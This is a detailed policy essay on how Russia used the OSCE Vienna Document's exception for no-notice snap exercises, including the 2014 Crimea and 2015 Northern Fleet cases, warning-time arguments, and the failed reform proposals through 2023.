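On 17 March Antonov said that Russia had informed the OSCE states as a "gesture of good will". According to TASS, he told reporters that the troops and equipment did not exceed the levels that require advance notification. For this to be true of the original 38,000 people, either more than 29,000 of them had to be outside the count or the force had to be divided among separate commands. This is easier for an exercise built around a fleet, since the crews of the 56 vessels, the naval aviators and the bomber crews are not counted. But if one command had 500 armoured combat vehicles, about 15 per cent of the announced 3,360 items of equipment, its exercise was notifiable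 however few soldiers it had.

The claim is harder to defend for the final total of 80,000 troops, because more than 71,000 of them would have to be excluded from the count. Those on Sakhalin and the Kurils were outside the zone. Some of the others may have been in ordinary training, as the Defence Ministry remarked on 18 March that March was the most intensive month of the winter programme. But troops following a training programme had warning, so the no-notice exception did not apply to them, and Russia again had to rely on the argument that they were too few to require notification or were under separate commands.

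Antonov could have said that the exercise was an alert and needed no advance notice, whatever its size. That would have settled whether Russia owed 42 days' notice, but not whether it had to invite observers. The exercise passed 72 hours on the morning of 19 March and continued until 21 March, so observers had a right to attend if 13,000 countable troops were in the field under one command. Russia could avoid that duty only by claiming that the exercise was smaller than this. By calling its notice voluntary, Russia also implied that it had no further obligations. At the end of the exercise, generals briefed foreign military attachés. Litzenberger dismisses such briefings as window dressing when they replace observation.

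On 16 March Norway's defence minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide, said that Norway would watch whether the exercise stayed within the rules and could take a violation to the OSCE. The next day Kjell Grandhagen, the head of military intelligence, said that no international agreement required advance notice of this type of exercise. On 20 March Søreide concluded that the exercise, though large, did not appear to need advance notice, and Norway made no complaint to the OSCE.

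This finding is good evidence because it came from the neighbour with the most to fear, whose intelligence service watches the Northern Fleet closely. But it is narrower than the usual summary, that Norway found no breach, because both officials spoke only about advance notice and not about observers. Søreide also qualified her statement with "as it looks now", a day before the exercise ended. Norway also had reasons to be lenient. NATO StratCom COE describes a division of labour in which Norway keeps tension with Russia low while the alliance provides deterrence.

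NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, criticised the snap exercises on 17 March as running "counter to the spirit" of the Vienna Document, but did not allege a breach. Golts, however, thought the General Staff wanted a bigger show than the rules permitted, so it announced one inspection and then added other exercises to confuse any Western government that demanded compliance. As evidence he cites Lieutenant General Andrei Kartapolov of the General Staff, who told the attachés at the final briefing that Russia had in fact held snap inspections in all its military districts.

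Golts is wrong about the caps he thinks Russia was evading, but Kartapolov's remark is still awkward for Moscow because it makes the exercises of 17 March and after look more like parts of a single nationwide test than unrelated training that fell in the same week by chance. The remark does not prove that one operational command ran them all, since each district could have run its own inspection. On the published evidence, Norway was right about the 42 days, but it remains unclear whether Russia should have admitted observers from 19 March.

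### False numbers and voluntary notices

To prove false reporting, a critic would have to show that a notice listed fewer countable troops than were in the field under one command. Comparing the notice with a total in the Russian press is not enough.

On 20 March 2015, the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 reported in a headline that the exercising force was nine times larger than Russia was telling Norway. NATO StratCom COE lists the report among its sources. If TV 2 was comparing with the total of 80,000, Russia had told Norway of about 8,900 troops, just below the notice threshold of 9,000. That number would fit Antonov's claim very well, but the headline doesn't show whether it was an honest count of the land forces in one command or had been adjusted to stay below the threshold.

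Litzenberger's case for deliberate under-reporting relies mostly on scheduled exercises, for which Russia repeatedly declared totals just below 13,000 and its officials later spoke of around 100,000. The record on snap inspections is different, although under-reporting there would be unsurprising. In February 2014 Russia publicly advertised a huge force and admitted that 38,000 troops came under the document. In *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE* (2017), the arms control specialist Pál Dunay offers some general support for the charge. He judges that compliance with the OSCE's military agreements is incomplete and that some activities "demonstrate the intention to cheat".

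Russia's main answer to complaints about secrecy is that it told other states more than it had to. The Russian Foreign Ministry counts four voluntary notifications in 2015, each giving detailed parameters of surprise drills in several military districts. NATO StratCom COE counts twenty snap exercises that year, so if both figures are right, Russia gave notice of one in five. Many of the other sixteen may have been small or east of the Urals.

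The notices were useful to the governments that received them, but calling them "voluntary" also helped Russia's legal position. The Foreign Ministry says that the notifications included "the forces that fall within the provisions of the Vienna Document". The announcement alone does not show whether those forces reached the thresholds. If they did, the notices were compulsory, and Russia was wrong to call them a courtesy. Otherwise, the notices went beyond the rules and created no duty to admit anyone.

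### What Washington found and how Moscow replied

The United States publishes a yearly report on how other countries keep their arms control commitments. The June 2015 edition contained its most direct accusation about exercises, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, summarised as saying that Russia may have violated the troop notification requirements. The report's formal finding was vaguer, citing Russia's selective implementation of the Vienna Document and a resulting "loss of transparency about Russian military activities". The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site that wanted a tougher line, complained that the State Department still did not know whether Russia was complying.

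Moscow answered within days that it was carrying out no "unusual military activity" and that Washington preferred propaganda to detailed discussion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Coerces Kiev and Violates Arms Treaties* (2015). Its longer reply to the next year's report covered the inspections and voluntary notices, and also made counter-accusations. Moscow said that Russian inspectors in Bulgaria had found several dozen American tanks, armoured vehicles and howitzers, along with other equipment, that nobody had declared at their briefing, and that Ukraine had not met its duties under the document for its operations in the Donbas. These complaints may be justified, but they do not bear on whether Russia's inspections were lawful.

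In the February 2014 case, the Russian Foreign Ministry did not explain which troops it had excluded or why. The United States referred to "selective implementation" but did not identify a paragraph that Russia had broken by holding a snap exercise. Either argument would have tested the case more directly than those the two sides made.

By 2020, the U.S. State Department no longer listed snap exercises among its specific charges against Russia. Its report on 2019 repeated the finding of selective implementation but based it on missing data on Russian units at Kursk and in Crimea and Georgia's breakaway regions, undeclared types of aircraft, the occupation of Crimea, and Russia's silence after a nuclear accident near Nenoksa, in the north of the country.

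The same report states more directly that Azerbaijan "failed to provide notification" of at least one major exercise. Azerbaijan had publicised an exercise in March 2019 with up to 10,000 personnel and up to 300 rocket and artillery systems, both above the notice thresholds at face value. It replied, much as Russia does, that the published totals included people and equipment outside the document's scope. The State Department did not try to disprove this. It based its finding on the 2012 decision that every state must announce at least one exercise a year, which can be applied without counting soldiers. The counting rules had made it too difficult to prove that the March exercise required notice, even though Azerbaijan's army is much smaller than Russia's and the totals were on its own ministry's website.

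### Use beyond the exception's purpose

Carpenter said in 2016 that Russia's conduct "violates the spirit, if not the letter" of the Vienna Document. He said that large snap exercises "appear structured to evade" the reporting requirements and that Russia had exploited loopholes. His reference to loopholes suggests that his government was not confident of proving a breach. Litzenberger likewise concedes that the document permits unannounced exercises, but objects that its drafters never meant states to use the limits on observation routinely. NATO accused Russia of having "deliberately circumvented" the requirements by routinely using the exception. The 2017 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records frequent use of the exception as a separate concern from splitting exercises into parts too small to report.

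The frequency of the snap exercises is, by itself, weak evidence that Russia misused the no-notice exception. An army undergoing reform has good reason to test its forces often, and the Russian exercises did reveal real faults.

The February 2014 inspection is much stronger evidence. Western governments had asked for the clause so that defenders could train against surprise attack, but Russia used an alert to pressure Ukraine while Russian troops were seizing Crimea. This went against the clause's purpose even if Russia met the deadlines and counted its troops correctly.

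The treatment of observers supports the same conclusion. By the fourth day, the test of how fast troops can leave their barracks is over, so foreign observers can no longer spoil it. The drafters reflected this in the 72-hour rule. The need for surprise cannot explain why Russia used its method of counting to avoid observation of inspections that lasted six days or more.

*Security Index* (2022), published by the Moscow think tank PIR Center, suggests that Russia could address some Western concerns by making its unannounced checks more transparent and opening its major exercises to full observation. It notes that the 2011 document already allows both.

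## What the missing notice cost in warning

The no-notice exception probably did little to reduce Europe's warning of the seizure of Crimea. American intelligence knew of the February 2014 exercise and distrusted it, and the troops who made the first moves in Crimea were too few for any notice rule to cover. Repeated use of the exception probably reduced warning more, because each harmless surprise exercise makes the next one a weaker sign of attack.

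The argument for a larger loss starts from the size of the exercise, and every later step is open to doubt. Without the exception, Russia would have owed 42 days' notice, assuming that the 38,000 troops it admitted were subject to the rules counted as one activity. Russia could not have given that notice, because the crisis it exploited had not happened by then. It would have had to drop the exercise or break the rule openly, and other governments would have taken a breach as a warning and acted on it.

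### A deadline of 15 January

Forty-two days' notice of an exercise starting on 26 February 2014 would have been due on 15 January. Yanukovych was still president then, and Putin, by his own account, decided to take Crimea only on the night of 22 February. If the General Staff had sent a notice the next morning, the exercise could not lawfully have begun until 6 April, almost three weeks after the annexation. The best argument for a strict rule is that under it a government cannot use a large exercise to exploit a crisis it did not foresee.

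But Russia may have been able to give notice in time. Antonov said the ministry had planned the exercise long before. If that was true, a strict rule would have led Moscow to send the notification in mid-January, and other governments would have had six weeks to get used to what looked like a routine winter exercise. Ukraine's copy would have gone to Yanukovych's government, an ally of Moscow. A general staff could also keep its options open by announcing more exercises than it meant to hold and cancelling the ones it did not need.

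If Russia had dropped the exercise, Kyiv would have had less reason to fear a second front. But the takeover could still have gone ahead, because it began days earlier with a force far below the 9,000-troop notification threshold.

### What an open breach would have signalled

A breach of the notification rule can signal hostile intent as long as states with peaceful intentions keep to it, even though the rule is unlikely to stop a state that is ready to seize its neighbour's territory. In *Undermining a measure of confidence*, Hughes (2021) examined how NATO responded to Soviet and Russian exercises between 1980 and 2017. He found that apparent breaches of the transparency rules worried the alliance more than the size or make-up of the exercises did, and he describes the rules as a "tripwire".

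Advance notification gave no warning in February 2014, partly because of the no-notice exception. On the evening of 26 February, NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, told reporters he had heard about the exercise during meetings that afternoon. "I suppose the Russians have lived up to all their obligations as regards transparency," he said, according to the transcript from NATO (2014). The next day a reporter asked him whether Russia would normally have informed the alliance sooner. Rasmussen answered that he had nothing to contradict Moscow's account, though the timing did not make things easier. According to NATO's transcript, he also said he had no information that Russia planned to intervene. Armed men had been holding the Crimean parliament since early that morning.

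Under a strict rule, Rasmussen could not have assumed that a notice sent that day complied. But governments would have learned of the breach only on 26 February, when Russia's actual notice arrived, so they would have gained no time. They might also have spent days arguing about whether it was a breach, since Russia could have claimed that the troops served under separate commands. In March 2015 Norway took four days to reach a view on an exercise next to its border.

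### What American intelligence saw

According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Scurries to Shore Up Spying on Russia* (2014), U.S. analysts and diplomats saw signs in December 2013 that Putin was interested in Crimea. The American military command in Europe asked for more satellite coverage, but the images showed typical movements at the Russian bases. In early February the U.S. ambassador in Kyiv, Geoffrey Pyatt, sent a team to Crimea, which heard about new political groups hostile to Kyiv but found nothing that suggested an invasion.

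The Washington Times (2014) reported that in the last week of February, intelligence agencies described two lorries of armed Russian troops in the Crimean port of Yalta. The exercise then increased the alarm. On 25 February, by the Journal's dating, the Russian Defence Ministry briefed the American military attaché in Moscow on plans for a huge exercise near Ukraine. If the date is right, Washington knew of the plans a day before the alert. American officials remembered that Russia had held an exercise before its 2008 war with Georgia, and the intelligence reports that followed the briefing put "exercises" in quotation marks.

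On 26 February James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, and other spy chiefs briefed President Obama. A spokesman for Clapper later told Reuters that the agencies had called Crimea a flashpoint that day and judged that the Russian military was probably preparing for possible operations there. They said these operations could begin "with little additional warning" (Hosenball, *Ukraine crisis*).

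Washington had a warning that correctly identified the location, prompted partly by the exercise. Six weeks' notice might even have weakened that warning, because the exercise's suddenness had helped make analysts suspicious.

Other officials were less alarmed, or later disagreed about how alarmed they had been. Two of Hosenball's sources said that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had thought a Russian move unlikely. Its director, Michael Flynn, responding to accusations of failure, said that it had raised its warning from moderate to imminent seven to ten days before the troops appeared, according to MPR News' *U.S. knew of 'imminent' move in Crimea, top official says* (2014). If he was counting back from 28 February, the agency called the move imminent before Putin says he decided on it.

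The most useful testimony comes from officials who spoke before they knew the outcome. In The Daily Beast's *Putin's Bluff?* (2014), a senior intelligence official called the exercise's timing suspicious but saw no reason to think it was more than an exercise. A congressional staffer who had seen the intelligence explained that too few medical units had gone to the border and that no intercepted message mentioned an invasion. Pentagon officials stressed on 27 February that they had not put American forces in Europe on alert, according to *Moscow Assures Hagel on Exercise Near Ukraine* (2014).

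Counting medical units is a sensible way to look for a large invasion, because an army that expects heavy casualties needs hospitals. Norberg also listed field hospitals and supply bases near the border among the signs that would precede an attack on eastern Ukraine. In February 2014 this test correctly indicated that the troops on the border would not invade, but it could not detect a takeover by a few hundred men who expected little resistance.

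### What satellites could not show

American satellites showed the troops gathering within reach of Crimea, so a written notice would have added little to what Washington knew about the exercise. The analysts lacked evidence of intent. They had intercepted no order, and one official told the Journal that nobody had been heard saying "Let's do this". The notification form would not have provided that evidence, because it contains only the purpose the state chooses to give. Notice would have been more useful to governments without their own satellites.

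The exercise also seems to have drawn attention to the wrong troops. The Journal reports that Washington was watching the forces on Russian soil while forces already in Crimea led the takeover. Many analysts had expected Putin to use the troops in the exercise, and officials admitted that they had underestimated the quality of the troops in Crimea. This is better evidence of a diversion than Norberg had, although it comes from officials explaining why they were surprised. It also supports a strict rule, since without the exercise analysts would have had fewer troops to watch elsewhere.

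Washington also lacked information for reasons unrelated to the exception. It had no drones over Crimea and no Americans on the ground to check reports. On 27 February officials did not know whether the men in the parliament were Russians or rogue Ukrainian police. One intelligence official said the United States had definitive information by that night, but analysts still could not express high confidence in the joint assessment for Obama.

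Ukraine had also ranked low among American intelligence targets. Hosenball describes a secret list from April 2013 that rated most Ukrainian subjects 4 or 5 on a scale where 1 was the highest priority. Russia had publicly mobilised its forces days earlier, and some sources in The Moscow Times' *After Crimea, West's Spies, Armies to Raise Russia Focus* (2014) thought that analysts had missed such an obvious clue because they had lost their skill at predicting the Russian leadership. A strict notice rule would not have fixed either problem.

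### Whether more warning would have helped

American officials doubted that they could have done much with better information. The Journal reported that the Obama administration thought it had few ways to stop Putin, and Hosenball points out that the United States lacked forces in the region and had no wish to fight Russia. Ukraine had more at stake, but parliament had removed Yanukovych only four days before the exercise, and the new leaders had few soldiers they could rely on.

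Warning did not prevent the invasion of February 2022. American officials had confidently predicted it for weeks, as von Twickel (2024) recalls in *The World Missed the Warning of 2014*. The build-up had lasted almost a year. Yet current and former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that Putin made his final decision only just before the attack, and that the CIA was still reporting in January that he had not made up his mind. A notice sent six weeks before an attack can therefore describe the troops accurately without revealing a decision to attack, because that decision may not have been made yet.

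Warning time matters more to an alliance that has to bring its forces from far away. In March 2014 General Philip Breedlove, NATO's top commander in Europe, said that a snap exercise "puts an incredible force at a border". According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he added that NATO could not defend against such a force unless its own troops were already there, and that it should reconsider where it kept them, especially in the Baltic states. A year later, The Moscow Times (2015) reported his warning that Russia could move large forces quickly "without major mobilization preparation". Neighbours used to get some of their warning from mobilisation, but an army needs less mobilisation if it practises leaving its barracks at a few hours' notice.

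NATO set up a task force that could deploy within 72 hours and stationed four multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states (Blankenship 2022, *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?*). It took these steps in response to the annexation of Crimea, so it might have taken them even if Russia had announced every exercise. But Breedlove's reasoning suggests that one consequence of short warning is the expense of keeping troops permanently near the border.

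### How frequent exercises weaken the signal

In May 2014 Breedlove said Russia had a habit of gathering troops close to a neighbour and calling it training. "Sometimes they exercise, sometimes they go across a sovereign border," he said, according to NATO. How worried a neighbour should be depends on how often these gatherings lead to a border crossing rather than an exercise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any month is 1 per cent and that the attacker always holds a large exercise first. In 10,000 such months there would be 100 attacks, each preceded by an exercise, and 9,900 peaceful months. If exercises also took place in 4 per cent of the peaceful months, that would add 396 exercises that did not lead to an attack. Only 100 of the 496 exercises would then precede an attack, so a neighbour that saw one would face about a 20 per cent chance of attack.

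If the same army holds exercises in half of all peaceful months, there are 4,950 harmless exercises, and the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The table gives some values in between.

| Share of peaceful months with an exercise | Harmless exercises in 10,000 months | Exercises before an attack | Chance of attack once an exercise begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 396 | 100 | 20% |
| 10% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
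| 25% | 2,475 | 100 | 4% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2% |

The attacker behaves the same way in every row. Only the number of harmless exercises changes, and at the highest frequency the neighbour learns almost nothing from an exercise. An exercise in half of all months amounts to six a year, the number of large snap exercises Anthony counts for 2013, although some of those took place far from Europe.

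Advance notice can restore some of the signal by separating the exercises into two groups. Suppose that exercises still take place in half of the peaceful months, but the army announces all except 396 of them six weeks ahead, and that an attacker can announce only half of its exercises in advance. An unannounced exercise then carries an 11 per cent chance of attack (50 in 446), and an announced one about 1 per cent (50 in 4,604). The neighbour can pay attention to the unannounced exercises and largely ignore the rest. But it will then miss the warning of half the attacks, which is the danger of false reassurance that critics of notification saw early on.

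If a crisis, such as the fall of a friendly government, raises the monthly chance of attack from 1 to 20 per cent, an exercise raises it to 86 per cent where peaceful exercises take place in 4 per cent of months, but only to 33 per cent where they take place in half of all months. Frequent exercises therefore weaken the warning when a government most needs it, although a 33 per cent chance of attack is still serious.

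Real analysts distinguish between exercises by their place, timing and types of unit. The Americans did so in February 2014 and became suspicious despite a year of Russian inspections. The example also assumes that every attack follows an exercise, so that a month without an exercise is safe. An attacker could exploit that belief. The numbers are invented to show how repetition weakens a signal, and they do not estimate the risk of a Russian attack.

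### What studies of exercises and conflict add

Statistical research bears on this question only indirectly. Much of it is about whether joint exercises, in which several countries train together, provoke or deter an opponent. A snap inspection involves one country's army, and its neighbours want to know whether that army will attack.

Blankenship summarises a study which found that joint exercises deter opponents when the participants are formal allies, but are less effective otherwise. He reasons that exercises are so common that their political meaning is ambiguous, which applies to snap exercises too. The study's data cover 1973 to 2003, ending a decade before the Russian inspections. A Stanford dissertation, *The causes and consequences of joint military exercises*, lists more than 5,000 joint exercises and finds that their use has grown since 1980.

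Vito D'Orazio tested the common belief that the regular American and South Korean exercises provoke North Korea. He compared their dates with a computer-compiled record of North Korean words and actions, and found no systematic escalation during or around the exercises. This is consistent with the idea that neighbours get used to routine exercises. But he studied one unusual rivalry, and the result does not show how North Korea would react to a large surprise exercise.

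*Exercises and Adversaries* (Garrett, Ford and colleagues, 2016), a student project for RAND, comes closest to addressing the question. It covers about 200 exercises from 1969 to 2016, each with more than 1,000 personnel, including many of the Russian snap inspections. Opponents often responded with exercises of their own, but accidents, lasting hostility and crises were rare. Garrett and colleagues rate an exercise as more threatening if it is nearby, large or held without notice.

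That rating is an assumption of the framework, so the study does not show that lack of notice makes a crisis more likely. The data come from press reports, which favour recent and well-publicised exercises, and 81 per cent of the cases date from after 2001. A run of Cold War exercises also appears twice in the published list. The detailed case studies cover only exercises that turned out badly, so they cannot show how often similar exercises passed without trouble.

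In one false alarm, in November 1983, parts of the Warsaw Pact's forces went on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in which staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to Heuser's *Military exercises and the dangers of misunderstandings* (2016), some Soviet commanders suspected that the exercise disguised a surprise attack. NATO held it every year and assumed that Moscow's spies would report its harmless purpose. East German military intelligence did report on it calmly, but that did not prevent the alert.

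Able Archer involved only a few hundred people, so a notification rule based on troop numbers would not have covered it. The exercise also shows the risk of overreacting to a clearer signal. Even in the first row of the table, where exercises are rare and the warning is strongest, four out of five exercises are harmless. A government that mobilised every time would usually be wrong, and mobilising could alarm the other side.

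## Proposals to narrow the exception and why none was adopted

Between 2014 and 2021, Western governments repeatedly asked for stricter rules on large alerts, and each time Russia refused to discuss changing the Vienna Document. Any change needs the agreement of all 57 OSCE states, so Russia's refusal left the no-notice exception as it was. In public, Western governments asked for more information about alerts but did not call for abolishing the exception, which also exempts NATO's own surprise tests from advance notice.

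Counting simultaneous exercises together would probably have been the most useful change, because Russia would then have found it much harder to keep its snap inspections below the observation threshold. The change would have placed little burden on armies, but no published description of the proposals includes it.

### Telling other governments before the troops

A state could notify its neighbours in confidence a day before a snap exercise begins, without telling its own troops. The neighbours would have time to study satellite images and alert their ministers, and a government that planned to use the exercise as cover would have to lie to them directly.

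The Russian Defence Ministry's briefing to the American attaché may have given Washington a day's warning of this kind in February 2014. The briefing did not change what happened in Crimea, but a binding rule would have given Ukraine the same warning.

Advance notice interferes little with readiness testing as long as it goes out late and to few people. NATO governments would also have to tell Moscow the evening before they tested the troops meant to defend them against Russia. The easiest way to evade the requirement would be to claim that the president gave the order only that morning, which outsiders could hardly disprove.

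### Observers before the 72nd hour

If observers had a right to attend after 24 hours instead of 72, a three-day alert could no longer end before observers were allowed in. Most units would have left their barracks by then, so the observers would disrupt little of the test. The host would need escorts and vehicles ready in advance. Preparing them could reveal that an alert was coming, but a permanent reception team would solve that problem.

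Governments now have three days to answer an invitation to observe an alert, so that period would have to shrink too. Even with both changes, observers could not have demanded access to the February 2014 exercise before 14:00 on 27 February, more than nine hours after armed men seized the Crimean parliament. They would also have visited training grounds in Russia, far from the troops in Crimea.

A 24-hour deadline would not have helped with the longer snap inspections either. Russia apparently kept observers away from those by counting no single activity as large enough to require observation, and it could have done the same under the shorter deadline.

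### A yearly limit on alerts

A limit on the number of snap exercises would make each alert a clearer warning. In the hypothetical example of the neighbour watching for an attack, if harmless exercises fell from six a year to one, the chance that a new exercise precedes an attack would rise from about 2 to about 11 per cent.

An annual limit on large no-notice inspections would restrict readiness testing more than any of the other proposals. By Gerasimov's count, Russia held about five a year up to late 2017, so a limit of one or two would leave some military districts untested each year. Once the state had used its quota, every brigade would know that it faced no large alert until January. The army could still alert single brigades as often as it liked, since these alerts normally fall below the notice threshold. It would mainly lose tests of higher headquarters and long-distance transport.

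A government could evade the annual limit on large alerts by splitting a large alert into small ones. It might not need to, because an attacker needs only one alert. The February 2014 inspection was the first large one of that year, so it would have been within any limit.

### Lower thresholds and joint counting

Lower thresholds would bring more alerts under the rules, though other governments would still hear of them only when the troops set out. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a draft resolution that, eight months before the first snap inspection, called for lower thresholds.

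Lowering the notice threshold would affect alerts mainly by making undercounting harder. With a threshold of 5,000 troops instead of 9,000, the 8,500 troops that Russia announced in February 2016 would have required notice if they served under one command. A state could still keep a force of 40,000 below the threshold, but it would have to divide the force among nine commands instead of five, which would be awkward.

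Soldiers would get no more warning than before, so the burden would be administrative, but it could still be a real obstacle. According to the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019), the record of a Forum for Security Co-operation meeting, Slovakia complained that states had for several years been cutting the money and staff they assigned to the Vienna Document.

Joint counting would treat all military activities a state starts within, say, two weeks as one activity, whoever commands them, so the total would not depend on how the general staff writes its orders. Russia's exercises of March 2015 involved 80,000 people. A combined count would very probably have passed 13,000 even without the sailors, the aircrews and the troops outside the zone, which would have given observers a right to attend. Other governments could also check a combined count more easily, because satellites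 can show that several brigades are in the field at once but not who commands them.

The troops would still get no warning, so the test would be just as effective. But the rule would be hard to draft. It would cover unrelated training in busy months, and the states would have to decide whether exercises by several allies count as one. A general staff could also start one exercise just as another ended.

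### Compulsory briefings and extra inspections

A briefing rule would require a state to explain an alert to the other states in person, perhaps within two days. This would barely weaken the alert as a test of readiness, and it would put the explanation on record so that the other states could later check it against events.

Requiring a state to explain a snap exercise would not ensure that the explanation was true. In February 2016, for example, Russia's public account did not match Shoigu's orders. A state could also refuse to attend meetings about its activities, as Russia did in April 2014 when meetings were held on its build-up near Ukraine.

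More inspections would let neighbours check the host's count themselves. But the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025) reports that Russia and Belarus have often used up their quotas early in the year by inviting each other to inspect. They could use up a slightly larger quota in the same way unless the rules reserved some inspections for alerts or stopped allies from taking them.

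### What governments proposed at the OSCE

Western governments put forward most of their proposals before a special meeting in November 2016, at which the states were due to issue a new edition of the Vienna Document. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a study for the PIR Center in Moscow, lists the main ones. The table combines that list with the OSCE's record of the 2019 meeting.

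| Date | Sponsors | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2016 | France, with all EU members | Lower thresholds for advance notice |
| By November 2016 | Germany | Possible independent fact-finding missions, and compulsory briefings on new types of weapons |
| By November 2016 | United States and Russia | Additional inspections |
| October 2019 | 32 states | A package that combined lower thresholds, more inspections, larger inspection teams and more openness about alerts |

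Germany's compulsory briefings concerned new weapons, not exercises. Carpenter told the OSCE in June 2016 that the United States and others had argued for "enhanced transparency" to offset the loss of confidence caused by large snap exercises. That October, in *Revisiting the 1996 OSCE Framework for Arms Control*, the American ambassador, Baer (2016), tried to persuade Moscow that lower thresholds and more inspections would benefit Russia too, since it had questions about NATO's activities.

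Germany presented the 2019 package on 23 October. The American delegation said the package would provide "greater transparency regarding large military activities conducted without prior notice to the troops involved". Romania referred to transparency over "no-notice military activities". The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany presents proposals to the OSCE on adjusting the Vienna Document* (2019) stated that "alarm exercises should be included in the Document". The document already includes such alerts, so the ministry presumably meant that they should face stricter rules.

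These phrases could cover early notice, a shorter wait for observers or a briefing, but they do not suggest a limit on the number of alerts. In the statements the OSCE published with its record of the meeting, no delegation mentioned confidential notice, a change to the 72 hours, a yearly limit or joint counting.

Georgia immediately joined the proposal's sponsors, bringing their number to 33, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint proposal to modernize Vienna Document 2011 presented in OSCE*. Neutral Switzerland was not a sponsor but welcomed the discussion. The United States hoped for agreement before the ministerial meeting at the end of 2020. At that meeting, Sweden's ambassador, Ulrika Funered, spoke for 45 states that wanted more military transparency (*OSCE Ministerial Council*, 2020), but there was still no agreement on a new text.

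### The consensus rule

The OSCE adopts a decision only if no participating state objects, so one objection can block a proposal that 45 of the 57 states support. In 2019 the Russian delegation also reminded the others of the old negotiating principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Under that principle, even a widely supported provision on alerts cannot be adopted until the states agree on the rest of the package.

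The rule slowed harmless changes as well. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control and Confidence- and Security-Building* (von Arx, 2012) describes the talks from their co-ordinator's point of view. In 2005 the states could agree only on a chair's statement, which has less political weight than a decision. It encouraged each state to announce one exercise a year below the threshold. The idea had broad support by 2011, but the states did not adopt it until October 2012.

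In November 2016, the only text ready for a new edition of the Vienna Document was a set of small additions that the states had already adopted in 2012 and 2013. Speaking for the United States, Panico (2016) said in *Reissuing the Vienna Document 2011* that Russia had blocked even this limited edition. The 2011 document and the later additions stayed in force.

Governments that want stricter rules can still agree on them among themselves, as Slovakia and Ukraine have done. The 33 sponsors could have promised one another early notice of alerts without Russia's agreement. That would have set an example, but most of them were worried about Russian alerts rather than one another's.

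### Russia's reasons and demands

The Russian delegation responded to the package at the October 2019 meeting, saying that NATO's strategy of military "containment" made agreement on a new text impossible. It cited allied troops in the Baltic states, Poland and Romania, new depots for reinforcements, and more flights over the Baltic and Black Seas and naval patrols in them. It called on NATO to reduce its activity near Russia's borders and return rotating troops to their permanent bases. It said Russia would consider an update only if NATO countries dropped their "unfriendly policies", respected Russia's interests and restored normal relations, above all between the armed forces.

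The delegation replied on alerts that Russia had often told other states about its inspections voluntarily and would continue to. The United States rejected voluntary measures as a substitute because some states would not carry them out. About a week after the meeting, a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that even a technical reissue made "no sense" during a confrontation, according to TASS's *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document*.

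According to Shakirov, the reasoning behind this position is that a separate update could not solve the underlying conflict, and a new edition would wrongly signal that cooperation was continuing. He adds that states made most progress on these measures when relations were good, and alongside treaties that limited forces. This is only partly right, because the Stockholm delegates agreed on compulsory inspections in 1986, four years before the two alliances signed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

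Other states had linked the Vienna Document to separate disputes before Russia did. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, and von Arx writes that some states then refused to negotiate on Vienna Document proposals. Russia had also once wanted changes to the document. By its own count it made 25 proposals between 2003 and 2014, and Shakirov credits it with initiating the 2012 decision on announcing smaller exercises.

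Russia's interests had changed by 2016 because it was now holding large alerts regularly, and a stricter rule would have restricted it more than other states. Russian officials did not give this as a reason, but it fits the timing at least as well as their complaints about NATO do.

The West also offered little in return. Shakirov suggests that Russia could ask for information on rotating forces, rules on navies and inspections of American missile defence bases. The American delegation credited only one of the measures it listed in 2019, larger inspection teams, to a Russian idea. A better offer might have started a negotiation, although Moscow's stated condition was a change in NATO's whole policy.

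Shakirov also saw a way for Russia to compromise without abandoning its position. Russia could define "modernisation" as a new edition of the document, so that small amendments would not count. It could then have accepted a single decision on alerts while still refusing the package, but it did not do so.

### NATO's own short-notice exercises

NATO had a practical reason to ask for openness instead of limits. Anthony reports that NATO leaders decided in September 2014 to create a rapid-reaction force and test it through short-notice exercises. The force is meant to reach a threatened ally within days, so commanders need to know whether it can leave on an unexpected order. In the 1980s, NATO governments had given the same reason for wanting the exception.

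Still, NATO needs the exception less than Russia does, because tests below all the notice thresholds don't require notice anyway and the alliance plans its largest exercises well ahead. At the same 2014 summit, its leaders ordered one for 2015 with 25,000 personnel in Italy, Portugal and Spain, which left ample time for 42 days' notice.

Counting exercises jointly could be more inconvenient for NATO. Anthony writes that in 2014 NATO looked through its calendar for exercises it could put under its own command, to show that the allies could act together. Russia would surely argue that such exercises should count as one. The alliance could accept this with little military disadvantage, because most of the exercises are planned, but it would have to admit more observers.

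A bargain covering both sides' fast-moving forces would be fairer. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Reducing the Risks of Conventional Deterrence in Europe* proposes limiting deployments and exercises in a zone where NATO and Russia meet, and requiring notice and observation of rapid-deployment forces outside it. This would address Russia's worry about reinforcements and its neighbours' worry about sudden build-ups. But it would be harder to agree on than the 2019 package because it would also restrict the troops each side counts on in an emergency.

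### From 2022 to the end of 2026

Since 2022 Russia has withdrawn from much of the system that the proposals were meant to improve. In early January 2022 it suspended other states' visits to check its yearly military data, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (2023). On 16 January 2023 it told the other states that it would no longer supply the data either. The European Leadership Network dates the second step to 2022, perhaps because it confused the two.

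According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023), Russia wrote in its letter that it refused to share the data because Ukraine had refused to take part in the 2023 exchange and the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia. A Russian official, quoted by TASS, added that such information helped Ukraine's armed forces. That is a serious argument for a country at war, though Russia had started the war. The official also said "We do not renounce our obligations", so Russia did not withdraw from the document.

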